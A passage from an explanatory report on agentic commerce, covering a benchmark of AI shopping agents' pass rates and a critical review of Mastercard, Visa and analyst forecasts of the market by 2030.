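On average, the models passed 57.2 per cent of runs, with the best passing 82.2 per cent and the worst 28.9 per cent. The best and worst scores match 37 and 13 passes out of 45, which would mean three attempts at each task, so small differences between models probably mean little. The average includes weak models that few shoppers would choose, but even the best model failed nearly one run in five, far too many for an agent that spends money without asking. The test covered the choice of product, which a token or passkey cannot improve.

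### Forecasts by companies with a stake

There are many more forecasts of agentic commerce than measurements of it, and many come from companies that hope to profit from it. Mastercard predicts that by 2030 one in ten online shoppers will routinely let agents buy and pay, and that these shoppers will spend £370 billion a year, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard one in ten shoppers to use AI by 2030*. The report behind these numbers combines the company's research with the views of four futurists.

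In its Australian announcement, Mastercard cited research suggesting that agentic commerce could "influence" 55 per cent of the country's consumer transactions by 2030, worth up to A$670 billion. Influence covers much more than payment. For example, an agent that compares two hotels might influence a booking that the traveller then makes alone, without an agentic token.

Hobart-Williams reported that other analysts' forecasts for 2030 range from a $5 trillion market to a tiny fraction of that. This range suggests that the analysts are counting different things as well as disagreeing about growth. McInerney's nearer-term expectation is more modest and easier to check. Visa thinks payments between businesses, particularly automatic invoice payments, will be among the first commercially successful uses.

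Mastercard's surveys of shoppers have a similar weakness. Among 26,000 parents and teenagers in 13 countries, 36 per cent of the teenagers said they were likely to use a shopping assistant run entirely by AI, compared with 24 per cent of the parents. Most respondents had presumably never tried one, and many of the teenagers are too young to have a credit card.

According to The Paypers' summary of Mastercard's report, Mastercard expects the United Kingdom, China, the United States and South Korea to be the first markets to adopt agentic commerce at scale. The list does not include India. Mastercard already has a test environment in the United Kingdom where shops can check how agents find their products, how payments perform at high volume and how disputes work before they open to customers.
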